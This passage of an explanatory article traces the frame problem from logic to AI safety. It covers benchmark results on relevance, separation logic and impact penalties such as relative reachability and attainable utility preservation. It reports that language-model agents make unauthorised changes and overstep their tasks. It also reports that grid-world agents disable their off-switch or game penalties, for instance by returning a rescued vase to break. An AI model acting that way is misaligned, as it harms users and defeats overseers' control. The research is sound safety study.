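| GPT-4o | 74 | 95 | 80 | 53 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82 | 66 | 67 | 60 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 76 | 82 | 73 | 69 |

ProRAC improved most, but not all, results for the two larger models. Wu and Liu suspect that ProRAC did badly on Visitall because the initial state lists every connection between places, which makes the relevant facts hard to extract. Copying every fact into each new state, which Raphael had thought too inefficient, can also cause errors, because the model has to write out the unchanged facts again after each action.

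All the published scores on the third set, ACPBench, are multiples of ten. This suggests about ten questions for each result, so small differences mean little. Wu and Liu also found wrong answers in ActionReasoningBench's answer key and corrected them, but they could not check every question.

They sorted the models' mistakes under the three classical problems. Sometimes a model changed the state of an object that the action did not affect, which is a failure to preserve unchanged facts. Sometimes it missed an indirect effect. For example, after someone moved a block off another and onto the table, a model recorded that the moved block had nothing on it but not that the block it had been on was now clear too.

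The third category, which Wu and Liu connect with the qualification problem, fits less well. It covers cases in which a model overlooked that an action's conditions were met, or invented extra ones. But the prompt had listed the conditions, so the model failed to follow a complete description. Wu and Liu give no counts for the categories in the main part of their paper, so readers cannot tell from it whether indirect effects cause more trouble than unchanged facts. The models date from 2024, and their scores should not be taken as a measure of current models.

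### Choosing what matters

*Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (Oka, June 2025) tested whether language models could select relevant facts. Each model received ten facts about a city and had to guide a visitor to the library. The facts included a café on the street, a broken-down car, an apartment building that might collapse at any moment, late trains, and mimosa blooming in a park. The model had to explain which facts affected the route and which it could ignore. It then had to revise the route because the path near the café had closed and the visitor also wanted to take a train to a museum.

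A separate task concerned the *symbol grounding problem*, the question of how symbols get their meaning. The models had to answer questions about an imaginary object called a "kluben", which is warm, soft and elastic and absorbs light. Oka tested 13 models or versions of models, five times on each task, without giving them any examples. ChatGPT 4o graded the answers out of 60. These are the average scores of the six best performers on the frame task:

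| Model | Frame task | Symbol grounding task |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT o3 | 53.6 | 56.6 |
| ChatGPT 4o | 47.0 | 53.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 44.6 | 54.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.0 | 48.4 |
| Phi-3-mini | 28.0 | 46.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 27.8 | 50.2 |

The other seven scored 19 or less on the frame task. Oka suggests that some models may be acquiring the capacities needed to respond to the two problems. The test is too easy to support this for the frame problem, because the models only had to sort ten preselected facts, not find them among Bar-Hillel's many millions. They were also told to sort them, which resembles the method of Dennett's third robot. The prompt included no map, so the right answer is often unclear. One of the models under test was also the grader.

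*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) surveys evidence that adding irrelevant details to a problem can spoil a language model's reasoning. Earlier information also interferes with models' recall of later updates, much more than it does in people. This interference fits the results with outdated notes about locks. The survey appeared in February 2026, but the studies behind these findings date from 2023 to 2025.

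### Long tasks and Fodor's conclusion

The success of AI agents on long programming tasks is better evidence than any of these tests about whether AI systems can judge what is relevant. For example, a program may display dates wrongly because of a setting in a file that seems unrelated to dates. Nobody gives the agent a list of facts that might matter, so it has to decide what to search for and which files to read, and revise those choices when a test fails. It would never finish if it examined every consequence of every edit, and it would rarely succeed if it chose what to read at random.

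This counts heavily against the conclusion that no computer could find and apply the right knowledge in a reasonable time. It counts less against Fodor's narrower claim about computation on sentence-like representations. A defender could say that large neural networks succeed because they work differently, and that decades of work on logical systems never produced the same ability. That would be a fair defence of Fodor's doubts about one theory of the mind, but the defender would have to give up any general argument against machines. An agent's success also does not show how people solve the problem, since a brain may solve it differently.

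Dreyfus's prediction has fared worse. Language models have no detailed model of a human body with its needs and pleasures, yet they often respond sensibly to what people care about. One explanation he did not consider is that the models learned from text written by people with bodies, which contains a great deal of information about what matters to them. Song and colleagues report that some researchers still blame the models' failures on learning from text alone, without acting in the world. Dreyfus's view may hold up better for a robot in a crowded kitchen than for an agent whose whole environment is text.

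Programming also makes the problem of relevance easier in one respect, because an agent can run tests that reveal when it has overlooked something. But tests cover only the requirements that somebody thought to test, so an agent can pass them all and still have deleted a file that its user wanted to keep.

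## Goals that leave things unsaid

A goal, like a set of tests, covers only what somebody thought to put into it. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, imagine a robot that has to move a box across a room and can knock over a vase of water on the way. Suppose it can take a direct route that breaks the vase or a detour that avoids it. If each route counts as one action, the axioms are:

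- delivered(result(a, s)) ↔ (a = direct ∨ a = detour ∨ delivered(s))
- intact(result(a, s)) ↔ (intact(s) ∧ a ≠ direct)

In the form Green used, the goal is ∃s delivered(s). Any situation in which the box has arrived satisfies it, whatever else has changed, so either route achieves the goal. The program can prove that the direct route breaks the vase and still return that route as the plan.

Effect axioms don't state what an action will leave unchanged, and goals don't state everything that should stay unchanged. Fixing one omission doesn't fix the other. The two axioms above are complete, but the vase still breaks because the goal doesn't mention it. Conversely, if the goal is delivered(s) ∧ intact(s) but the program has no axiom about what happens to the vase, it can't prove that the vase survives the detour, so it finds no plan even though a good one exists.

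In a room with 50 fluents, a goal that mentions only one leaves the other 49 unspecified. Adding a clause to keep each of those unchanged would take far fewer sentences than the 960 frame axioms in the earlier example, but the clauses would apply only to that goal, and 20 such goals would need 980. Some of the clauses would also be wrong, since the robot can't deliver the box without changing its own position. Watching the robot would show whether the vase breaks, but not whether anyone minds.

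### "And nothing else"

The gap can be stated exactly for computer programs. A specification gives a precondition, which must be true before a procedure runs, and a postcondition, which must be true afterwards. Suppose a procedure is meant to withdraw $50 from Ann's bank account, and its postcondition is that her balance has fallen by $50. A procedure that also empties Bill's account would meet this specification.

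The specification is a goal for the programmer who writes the procedure and an effect axiom for anyone proving something about a program that uses it. Because it leaves out Bill's account, the programmer is free to empty that account, and the user can't prove that Bill still has his money.

Borgida, Mylopoulos and Reiter (1993), in *"And nothing else"*, related this difficulty to the frame problem. (Reiter also devised successor state axioms.) They found that specifications became long and hard to change because writers had no way to state that a procedure "changes nothing else (unless otherwise explicitly stated)". The problem was worst in object-oriented programs, where one type of object inherits properties and procedures from another. For example, if someone adds a savings account type with an interest rate, every procedure inherited from ordinary accounts may need a new clause to specify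 that the rate stays the same.

The words in brackets are needed because the ramification problem arises here too. If the bank also stores the total of all its balances, a withdrawal has to change that total as well, so a literal "nothing else changes" would make the specification impossible to meet.

*Separation logic* has a neater solution for computer memory. Reynolds (2002), in *Separation Logic*, presents it as an extension of Hoare logic, in which {p} c {q} means that if p is true before command c runs, and c finishes, then q is true afterwards. Hoare logic already had a rule for carrying over unchanged facts:

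from {p} c {q}, infer {p ∧ r} c {q ∧ r}

provided that c changes no variable in r. This works for ordinary variables, since x := 4 leaves y = 3 true. It fails when variables hold the addresses of memory cells. Let x ↦ 3 describe a piece of memory that consists of one cell, at address x, containing 3, and let x ↦ − describe such a cell with any contents. The command [x] := 4 writes 4 into the cell at address x. The rule would then allow:

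{x ↦ − ∧ y ↦ 3} [x] := 4 {x ↦ 4 ∧ y ↦ 3}

With ∧, both descriptions apply to the same cell, so x and y are the same address. The command overwrites the 3, even though it doesn't change the variable y.

Peter O'Hearn's *frame rule* replaces ∧ with ∗, pronounced "and separately". The formula p ∗ r is true if the memory can be split into two parts that share no cell, with p true of one part and r true of the other. The rule, with the same proviso about variables, is:

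from {p} c {q}, infer {p ∗ r} c {q ∗ r}

It yields a correct result for the two variables, because x and y must now be different addresses:

{x ↦ − ∗ y ↦ 3} [x] := 4 {x ↦ 4 ∗ y ↦ 3}

The rule is sound because {p} c {q} in separation logic also guarantees that c can run on only the cells that p describes, plus any it creates itself, without causing a memory fault. A proof that a command does its job therefore also proves that it leaves the rest of the memory alone, so nobody has to write frame axioms. In a later survey, also titled *Separation Logic*, O'Hearn (2019) explains that the rule's name is a homage to the frame problem. By then Facebook was using a program based on this logic to catch thousands of bugs a month. When announcing another method in *Framing the frame problem (new paper)* in 2015, though, the computer scientist Bertrand Meyer still called the frame problem one of the most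 vexing open problems in verifying programs.

The frame rule depends on a clear boundary between the memory cells a command uses and all others. A robot carrying a box has no such boundary, since it wears down the floor, drains its battery and may brush against anything near its path.

### Instructions not to disturb

Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, addressed the gap in goals for planning programs. They imagined a "softbot", or software robot, that is told to bring disk use below 90% and does so by deleting irreplaceable files without backing them up. They proposed two kinds of instruction that a user could give once and that would apply to every later goal:

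- dont-disturb(C) means that wherever C is true at the start, it must stay true in every situation the plan passes through.
- restore(C) means that wherever C is true at the start, it must be true again at the end, unless the goal itself requires it to be false.

An agent refuses a goal that it can reach only by violating a dont-disturb instruction, but a goal takes priority over restore.

To protect files, a user could write dont-disturb(ontape(f) ∨ isfile(f)), so that every file must either have a copy on tape or still exist. Suppose the softbot considers deleting a paper that isn't on tape. Its planner compares each effect of the deletion with each instruction and finds that the deletion would make this condition false. The softbot can copy the paper to tape first or look for another way to free the space.

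In the same way, dont-disturb(intact(x)) would make the robot take the detour round the vase, but the weaker restore(intact(x)) might not. Weld and Etzioni's planner first finds a plan for the goal and only then adds steps to clean up, so it could choose the direct route and then have no way to mend the vase. They acknowledged this flaw but had not met it in the cases they tried, such as searching through compressed mail files and compressing them again. Most actions on a computer or in a kitchen can be reversed.

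Both instructions cover only changes the agent makes itself. Weld and Etzioni considered extending them to everyone's changes, but feared that the agent would start tidying up while people were still working.

Their method can supply what a goal leaves unsaid only if the action descriptions are already complete. They assumed that the agent has complete information and that each action's description lists everything the action changes. If the description of the direct route omits the vase, the planner detects no conflict. Someone also still has to think of vases, but only once rather than for every goal.

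### Other things equal

Wellman and Doyle (1991), in *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, asked what a goal tells us about a person's preferences. It can't mean that every outcome in which the goal is true is better than every outcome in which it is false. A hungry monkey may get its bananas and then slip on a peel. They proposed instead that a goal is something an agent prefers to its opposite, *other things being equal*. In symbols, γ is a goal if

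(γ, w) ≽ (¬γ, w)

for every possible state w of everything else, where ≽ means "is at least as good as".

For the robot, this means that delivering the box is at least as good as not delivering it if the vase is intact in both cases or broken in both cases. The definition doesn't determine whether delivering the box is worth breaking the vase, or even whether delivering it with the vase intact is better than delivering it with the vase broken. The goal doesn't specify how the user feels about the vase, but a planner that returns either route acts as if the user doesn't care.

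Wellman and Doyle used a raincoat to demonstrate a weakness in the definition. Someone likes wearing a raincoat in the rain but not when it is dry. If the features of an outcome are "wearing a raincoat" and "being out in the rain", then wearing a raincoat is not a goal, because the preference depends on the weather. But one can describe the same outcomes with three other features: whether the person is wearing a raincoat, whether they are wearing one in the dry, and whether they are without one in the dry. In dry weather, changing the first feature also changes the other two. Only comparisons in the rain keep the other features fixed, so wearing a raincoat becomes a goal. What counts as "other things" therefore depends on how one describes the world, as it did with Fodor's fridgeons.

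### From silence to indifference

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. A reward function has to give every outcome a number, so it can't leave a preference open as a goal can. If the number depends only on the box, a delivery that breaks the vase earns the same reward as one that does not. Amodei and colleagues wrote that an objective that focuses on one aspect of a large environment "may implicitly express indifference" over the others.

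Suppose the reward is 1 for delivering the box, minus 0.01 for each step. If the direct route, which breaks the vase, takes 10 steps and the detour takes 14, the rewards are 0.90 and 0.86. A planner given only the goal might return either route. An agent that has learned to maximise this reward will break the vase every time to save four steps.

A footnote to the passage says that the difficulty "seems related to the frame problem", which it describes as an obstacle to specifying knowledge efficiently. Both problems would require someone to write down a great many things that ought to go without saying. The resemblance ends there, because an agent that could perfectly predict the effects of its actions would still be indifferent to whether the vase broke.

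Amodei and colleagues hoped for a general remedy for side effects, meaning changes that are neither part of the goal nor needed to achieve it. One such remedy would be a penalty on change itself. They expected side effects to be bad on average because people may already have arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. This argument is convincing for an office but less so for a flooded cellar, which nobody arranged that way. They also pointed out that nobody needs to avoid a side effect that everyone likes.

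### How many eggs

The instruction "and leave the rest alone" can't be added to every goal, because many tasks require large changes. Weld and Etzioni note that making an omelette requires breaking some eggs, and ask how many the agent should break. They considered telling the agent to use as few as possible, but it might then have to examine every plan to find the one that uses the fewest.

If "the rest" means everything the goal doesn't mention, the robot can't move, because the goal mentions only the box. If it means everything the goal doesn't require the robot to change, the robot can move and has to take the detour. But if the vase stands in the only doorway, delivering the box requires moving or breaking the vase, so a robot that can't pick up the vase is allowed to smash it. Many people would rather wait for the box. Weld and Etzioni's robot would not go if the user had protected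 the vase with dont-disturb, and would go ahead if the user had chosen restore, so the user has to decide between them beforehand.

Amodei and colleagues mention a cleaning robot that should throw away stray sweet wrappers but put a stray mobile phone aside. The robot has to remove both to clear the floor, but somebody probably wants the phone back. To apply "leave the rest alone" correctly, the robot needs information about what people value, even though the instruction was supposed to save people from writing that information down.

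### Written rules for language models

Companies now give their models instructions of this kind in ordinary English. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how its models should behave, gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to "clean up my desktop" and loses all the files on it. The assistant has achieved the goal as worded, since an empty desktop is clean. OpenAI classes this as a misunderstanding of the task. It wants the model to consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask when appropriate. The model should also take extra care with actions that are hard or impossible to reverse, such as sending an email or deleting a file. In *Our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI describes a model that fills in missing details by itself "while carefully controlling real-world side effects".

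Some of these rules work like the defaults of nonmonotonic logic. The lowest-ranking ones, called guidelines, apply unless the context implies otherwise. For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate cancels the guideline against swearing without mentioning it. In default logic, someone would have to write that exception down, whereas a language model is expected to recognise it. This makes the rules short and flexible, but they have no counterpart to the check that Weld and Etzioni's planner made before adding an action. OpenAI acknowledges that the models in its products do not yet fully follow the document.

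Asking works well for the vase in the doorway, since one question settles whether the box can wait. It works less well for the desktop, because an assistant that asks before every deletion is little use to someone with 10,000 temporary files, and one that asks only when it is unsure will not ask about a file it wrongly classifies as junk.

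## Penalties for changing the world

Instead of telling an AI system what to leave alone, designers can make every large change costly to it. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, suggested this for very powerful systems with crude goals. Such a system might shut down the internet because someone told it to filter spam. Its designers could add clauses forbidding this and other disasters, but the more the system can do, the more clauses they need. Armstrong and Levinstein instead gave it the utility function

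U = u − μR

where u measures success at the task, R measures how much the system changes the world, and μ sets the importance of R. They put an upper limit on u but not on R, so that no amount of spam filtering could make up for an enormous impact.

R compares the world with the system switched on to the world in which it was never switched on. The switch-on signal passes through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it, so the system can estimate what would probably happen if it stayed off. Any action moves some particles, so Armstrong and Levinstein describe the world by billions of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. R is the largest difference that switching on the system makes to the probability of any combination of these values. They hoped that no system could gain great power without disturbing some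 of these quantities.

The penalty compares probabilities because trivial actions can have large consequences by chance. If the system serves a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits, and this tips a close election, the action doesn't count as high impact, because nobody could have predicted the result.

### The price of a vase

Later researchers tested simpler penalties on reinforcement learning agents. The agent maximises

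task reward − β × d

where d is the deviation of the actual state from a baseline state, and β is a weight. A state here is a snapshot of the world, like a situation in McCarthy and Hayes's sense.

Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 for delivering a box. Taking the short path subtracts 0.2 from the reward and breaks a vase, while taking the long path subtracts 0.3 and does no damage. Let d be the proportion of states that the robot can no longer reach. Every arrangement of the room has one version with the vase intact and one with it broken. Breaking the vase makes all the states with it intact permanently unreachable, so d is 0.5.

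| | Task reward | Deviation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short path | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 − 0.5β |
| Long path | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |

The robot takes the long path once β exceeds 0.2, although nobody mentioned the vase in its reward. If the vase stands in the only doorway, going through yields 0.8 − 0.5β and staying put yields 0, so the robot smashes the vase unless β is more than 1.6. But with β that high, it also would not break an egg to make an omelette worth 0.8, because the penalty treats breaking an egg the same as breaking a vase.

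### What to compare with

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compared three baselines:

- the *starting state*, which is how things were when the agent began
- *inaction*, which is how things would be now if the agent had never acted
- *stepwise inaction*, which is how things would be now if the agent had skipped only its latest action

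A penalty for departing from any of these makes sense only if the world is usually better left alone. Rohin Shah and colleagues defended this assumption in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019) by arguing, as Amodei and colleagues had, that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. AIhub's *Learning what to do by simulating the past* (2021) gives the example of a house of cards. You know not to knock it down because somebody must have cared enough to build it.

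Shah and colleagues turned this into a method that infers what people want from the present state, by considering how people with different preferences would have acted in the past. An intact vase in a busy room is evidence that people have avoided it. An ordinary carpet is little evidence, since it would look the same whether or not people minded walking on it. The original method has to simulate every past that could have led to the present, which is feasible only in tiny worlds. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) approximated this simulation with learned models and reproduced a simulated robot's skill from a single state.

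Each baseline can still give an agent bad incentives. In one small grid world used by Krakovna and colleagues, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. An agent that uses the starting state as its baseline takes the sushi off the belt, because it can't return to that state once the customer eats the sushi. Krakovna and colleagues expected Shah's method to interfere in the same way when other people are changing the world.

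In another world, the belt carries a vase that will fall off the end and break, and the agent earns a reward for rescuing it. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so the inaction baseline treats an intact vase as a deviation. To avoid the penalty for that deviation, the agent lifts the vase off the belt, collects its reward, and then puts the vase back on the belt to break.

Stepwise inaction removes this incentive, because it penalizes the agent for each change only once, when the agent makes it. But if an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is already falling by the next step and will break no matter what the agent does. The penalty therefore has to include a forecast of what would happen if the agent did nothing more.

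Even this forecast can fail. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that opens the front door to go shopping and lets in a wind that will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door. After that, the forecast of what would happen anyway includes the breakage, so the agent gains nothing by shutting the door behind it.

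### Relative reachability

The deviation also needs a measure. A simple one is whether the agent can still get back to the baseline state, but this gives the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues proposed *relative reachability*, which considers every state the agent might want to reach:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Here s is the actual state, s′ is the baseline and |S| is the number of states. The sum runs over every state x, and R(s; x) is 1 if the agent can get from s to x and 0 if it cannot. The vase calculation used this version. In a discounted version, R is smaller the longer the agent takes to get from s to x, so even reversible changes incur a penalty.

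They tested the measures in the two conveyor-belt worlds and in a third where the agent must push a box out of its way. Pushing the box either down or to the right is irreversible, but the downward push traps it in a corner. With the simple measure, the agent chose the corner under every baseline. The results for discounted relative reachability were:

| World | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
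|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | takes the sushi | leaves the sushi | leaves the sushi |
| Vase on a belt | rescues the vase | puts the vase back | rescues the vase |
| Box | avoids the corner | avoids the corner | avoids the corner |

Undiscounted relative reachability also passed all three tests with the inaction baseline, because lifting the vase off the belt is reversible and incurs no penalty, so the agent gains nothing by undoing it.

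These results somewhat overstate how well the method works, because the researchers chose, for each combination, the β that scored best on a hidden measure of performance that included the side effects. A designer who had such a measure could use it as the reward instead. Computing relative reachability exactly also requires comparing all pairs of states, which is impractical outside small grids.

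### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measured what an agent could still achieve instead of which states it could reach. They gave it a set of extra reward functions, which it does not pursue. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most that the agent could expect to earn from the i-th of these if it did action a in state s and then pursued only that reward. With ∅ for doing nothing, and β for their λ, the agent maximises:

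R(s, a) − β × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

The division keeps the penalty from depending on the units of the extra rewards. This method, *attainable utility preservation* (AUP), uses stepwise inaction as its baseline. Breaking a vase affects every goal that involves vases. Turner and colleagues argued that an agent that stays able to pursue many goals will probably stay able to pursue the one its designers should have given it. They generated the extra rewards at random, and five were enough to prevent the side effect in one test world.

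AUP penalises gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that disables its off-switch can achieve more than one that its operators have shut down, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage disabling the switch. In five grid worlds, AUP with a perfect model of the environment had the best outcome every time. Relative reachability with the inaction baseline failed two of the tests, disabling the off-switch in one and returning the rescued vase to the belt in the other. Turner and colleagues attributed the failures to its baseline and its disregard of gains, and expected it to pass all five tests with AUP's choices for both. A version of AUP that learned without a model also disabled the off-switch, because the benefit of doing so came only after a delay.

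Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, then tried AUP in SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. The agent earns rewards for creating grey cells or removing red ones. Its reward ignores green cells, and the researchers count damage to them as side effects. They used one extra reward, from a neural network trained to compress views of the game into a single number. The table compares AUP with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, trained without a penalty.

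| Task | AUP's reward | AUP's side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells, easy version | higher than PPO's | 28% of PPO's |
| Create grey cells, more green cells present | lower than PPO's | 63% of PPO's |
| Create grey cells while yellow cells appear at random | 111% of PPO's | 39% of PPO's |
| Remove red cells | about the same as PPO's | about 75% of PPO's |

An agent with a simple penalty for differences from the starting state did less damage than AUP in two of the three static tasks, though it earned less reward. When yellow cells kept appearing, it wandered and usually earned nothing. AUP agents with a large enough β stopped moving altogether.

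### Keeping future tasks possible

In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues derived a penalty from a reason for caring about side effects, which is that people may want the agent to do something else in the same place later. A broken vase can't hold flowers. They reward the agent for how easily it could carry out a possible next task. Leaving out a factor that spreads the reward over time, the extra reward is

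β × Σ F(i) γⁿ

where F(i) is the probability of task i, n is the number of steps it would take from the current state, and γ is slightly less than 1. An impossible task contributes nothing.

On its own, this reward makes the agent take the sushi, since later tasks involving sushi become impossible once a customer eats it. Krakovna and colleagues therefore replaced n with the larger of n and n′, where n′ is the number of steps the task would take if the agent had done nothing so far. With this change, the agent earns nothing by saving sushi that the customer would have eaten anyway. They proved that in worlds without chance, the corrected reward never gives the agent a reason to interfere. In such worlds it creates the same incentives as relative reachability, so its main advance over that method is its justification.

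Another test of the future-task method used a puzzle where the agent collects coins and can reach them faster by pushing boxes into places from which they can't be recovered. A reward for being able to return to the starting state did not help, because collecting a coin already makes that impossible. The agent got every box stuck in both the two-box and three-box versions. The exact future-task method left no boxes stuck in the two-box version but ran out of memory on the three-box one. A neural network approximation left an average of 0.53 boxes stuck in the smaller puzzle and 1.04 in the larger.

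### Objections and replies

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, argued that doing nothing is a poor baseline for a system that has to keep acting, since a self-driving car that does nothing on a motorway crashes. Krakovna and colleagues had noticed in 2018 that, with this baseline, an agent driving on a winding road gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. In 2020 they responded to the general worry about doing nothing by saying that a baseline is meant to show what happens by default, not what is safe. This helps to separate the agent's effects from everyone else's, but the spilled coffee still goes unpenalized, and they left the choice of baseline to later work.

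The agent should undo some of its effects but not others. It should shut the front door, for example, but putting the vase back on the belt would defeat the purpose of the task. The future-task method allows both actions, and its inventors suggested continuing to reward the agent for as long as the vase is safe. Lindner and colleagues objected that this reward might outweigh other damage, that many tasks have no clear end, and that an agent still receiving reward has a reason to resist being shut down. They proposed using a causal graph to identify the consequences of reaching the goal and protecting only those from being undone. They had no solution for tasks without a single goal state.

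Better prediction can make a penalty less useful. An agent that can foresee how its movements will alter next month's weather is penalized for every step, so either it stays still or the penalty's weight, β, is too low to prevent real harm. Lindner and colleagues thought that comparing probabilities, as Armstrong and Levinstein had proposed, might solve this, but they knew of no working method that did so.

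Their most serious objection is that the size of a change does not show whether it is bad. In their example, an agent that runs a chemical plant is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. It may choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that releases a lot of harmless oxygen. Raising β only shuts the plant down. The penalty would also discourage the agent from removing carbon dioxide from the air, even at no cost.

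One answer, from an earlier online debate titled *Best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, was that a penalty can depend on human values as long as it is easier to design than a full account of them. The example was Shah's method, which gets its information from the state of the world without asking anyone. This is a reasonable defence of the research, but it means giving up the hope that an agent could avoid harm without any information about what people value.

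The weight is also hard to set. A designer might start with a high β and lower it until the agent does something useful, but Lindner and colleagues warned that a single reduction could take the agent from doing nothing to doing harm. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts AUP's penalty to language-model agents and, during use, raises the weight after bad outcomes and lowers it after good ones.

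### Side effects of language-model agents

An agent with access to email and a file system might reach too many states to list, so several studies from 2026 compare what the agent did with what the user authorised, rather than with a baseline state. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) defines an agent's *collateral damage* as every change it made to emails, calendars or support tickets that the user had not authorised, apart from routine bookkeeping. If a user asks for a reply to a customer and the agent also comments on a linked internal ticket, the comment counts as collateral damage even if it does no harm.

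Eleven models each attempted 201 office tasks, and 15.2% of the runs included an unauthorised change. Among runs that achieved the goal, the figure was 12.8%. This second figure includes runs on 45 deliberately ambiguous tasks, such as a request to forward Alice's email when two emails fit. The agent should ask for clarification on these tasks, but the benchmark counts their goals as met whatever the agent does. On the 156 clear tasks, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorised change. The table gives percentages for six of the models.

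| Model | Goal achieved | Unauthorised change | Acted without asking on ambiguous tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.6 | 5.5 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.1 | 7.5 | 26.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.5 | 12.4 | 40.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6 | 13.4 | 31.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 87.6 | 23.9 | 62.2 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 90.5 | 25.9 | 60.0 |

GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 were about equally successful, but DeepSeek made unauthorised changes three times as often. All the models had instructions to ask when a request was ambiguous. In a further test on three models, a policy of confirming changes before making them reduced collateral damage by 52–71% but lowered the rate of achieved goals by 13–17 percentage points. A designer who raises β faces much the same trade-off.

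Coding agents overstep too, but the measured rate depends heavily on the test. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Code never exceeded its task when the prompt stated what it was allowed to do, but did so in 17.1% of the same scenarios without that statement. *SNARE* (2026) reports a rate of 19.51% over 10,000 runs, but its method searches for situations that provoke such behaviour, so the rate in ordinary use is probably lower. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) analyses 20,574 real sessions and reports that 10.2% of the episodes of misalignment involved an agent doing more than the developer had asked.

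Such counts treat a leftover test script and a deleted backup alike. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) instead instructs its grader to distinguish changes the task required from expansions of its scope, and to consider how vague the request was and how easily someone could reverse the agent's actions.

Reversibility is also the basis of some safeguards. *Can You Undo It?* (2026), which cites relative reachability as a precedent, sorts agents' actions into classes by fixed rules, although people must still judge what belongs in the records the rules use. *POLAR* (2026) searches for a sequence of actions that would undo a proposed one, scores the proposed action on how reversible it is, and blocks it if the score is too low. A fully reversible action scores up to 1, one that a later action can only partly remedy scores less, and one with effects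 outside the system scores 0. A routine confirmation to a customer and an email that leaks a password would therefore both score 0, so the safeguard needs another way to tell them apart.

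## Are inertia defaults a forerunner of impact penalties?

Inertia defaults and impact penalties both favour as little change as possible, and both save someone from listing everything that ought to stay the same. These similarities don't show that the second idea grew out of the first, because the two do different jobs. A program with an inertia default predicts that the vase will still be intact if the robot takes the detour, while an agent with an impact penalty chooses the detour for that reason. The agent needs a prediction before it can apply the penalty, and an inertia default is one way to get it, so a planner could use both.

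| | Inertia default | Impact penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | deciding what to believe | deciding what to do |
| Quantity minimised | a set of abnormalities | a number, multiplied by a weight |
| Point of comparison | the situation just before the action | the starting state, or what inaction would have brought |
| What overrides it | information that something changed | a large enough reward |
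| Cost of a mistake | a false belief | damage, or an agent that does nothing useful |

In 1987 Jon Doyle described a default as a preference for making a certain assumption, which makes defaults a little more like impact penalties. But a program that assumes the vase is intact drops the assumption when it receives evidence that the vase is broken. The default gives it no reason to prevent the breakage.

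Circumscription can't rank two models if neither one's set of abnormalities contains the other's. A weighted sum ranks them unless they tie, although the ranking is only as good as the weights. A sum also lets reward offset a penalty, so an agent will accept any change with a finite penalty if the reward is high enough. Circumscription has no such tradeoff, because it allows only the abnormalities that the premises require.

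The two points of comparison are the same when only the agent changes anything. Doing nothing then leaves the world as it was, so the stepwise inaction baseline is the previous situation. Most early examples in the situation calculus describe a world like this. In the sushi belt example, however, a bare inertia default would predict that the sushi stays where it is, whereas under the inaction baseline the customer eats it.

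### Changes in the wrong place

In the Yale shooting problem, minimising abnormality allows a model in which Fred survives because the gun becomes unloaded for no reason. An agent with the inaction baseline seems to do something similar when it rescues a vase from the conveyor belt, collects its reward and puts the vase back to break. In both cases, an extra change at one time removes a difference at another.

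The similarity is mostly superficial. The program has a false belief about a fixed series of actions, while the agent is right about the vase and actually puts it back. Whether the agent is wrong to undo its own action also depends on its goal. Krakovna and colleagues want the agent to shut the front door behind it, even though this undoes its earlier action of opening the door, because the open door was only a means of getting to the shop.

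A variation on the shooting story separates the two questions. Suppose a robot has to test the trigger of a loaded gun that is pointing at Fred, and it can unload the gun first. It was absurd to predict that the gun would become unloaded before the shot, but unloading it is now the right plan. If shooting leaves the gun loaded, as in the original axioms, a penalty that counts changed facts is the same for both plans, since each changes one fact. Undiscounted relative reachability favours unloading the gun, because the robot can reload it but can't revive Fred. Whether a change can be undone matters when choosing a plan, but it isn't evidence about whether Fred died.

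The repairs have more in common than the failures because both rule out trades between different times. In 1997 Sheila McIlraith held the facts before each action fixed while minimising abnormality, so that a program could not trade an abnormality at one step for one at another. Stepwise inaction penalises each change only once, so the agent can't cancel the penalty later. Ruling out these trades has no drawback in the shooting problem, but with an impact penalty it removes the agent's reason to shut the door.

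### Effects of effects

Logicians had to make exceptions to the inertia default for indirect effects, such as the suitcase lid that opens when both latches are up. An impact penalty should not make the same exceptions, because many of the side effects people worry about are indirect, such as a vase breaking when a robot drives across the room. The causal rule that exempts the lid from the default is therefore also a reason to penalize whoever lifted the latch for opening the lid.

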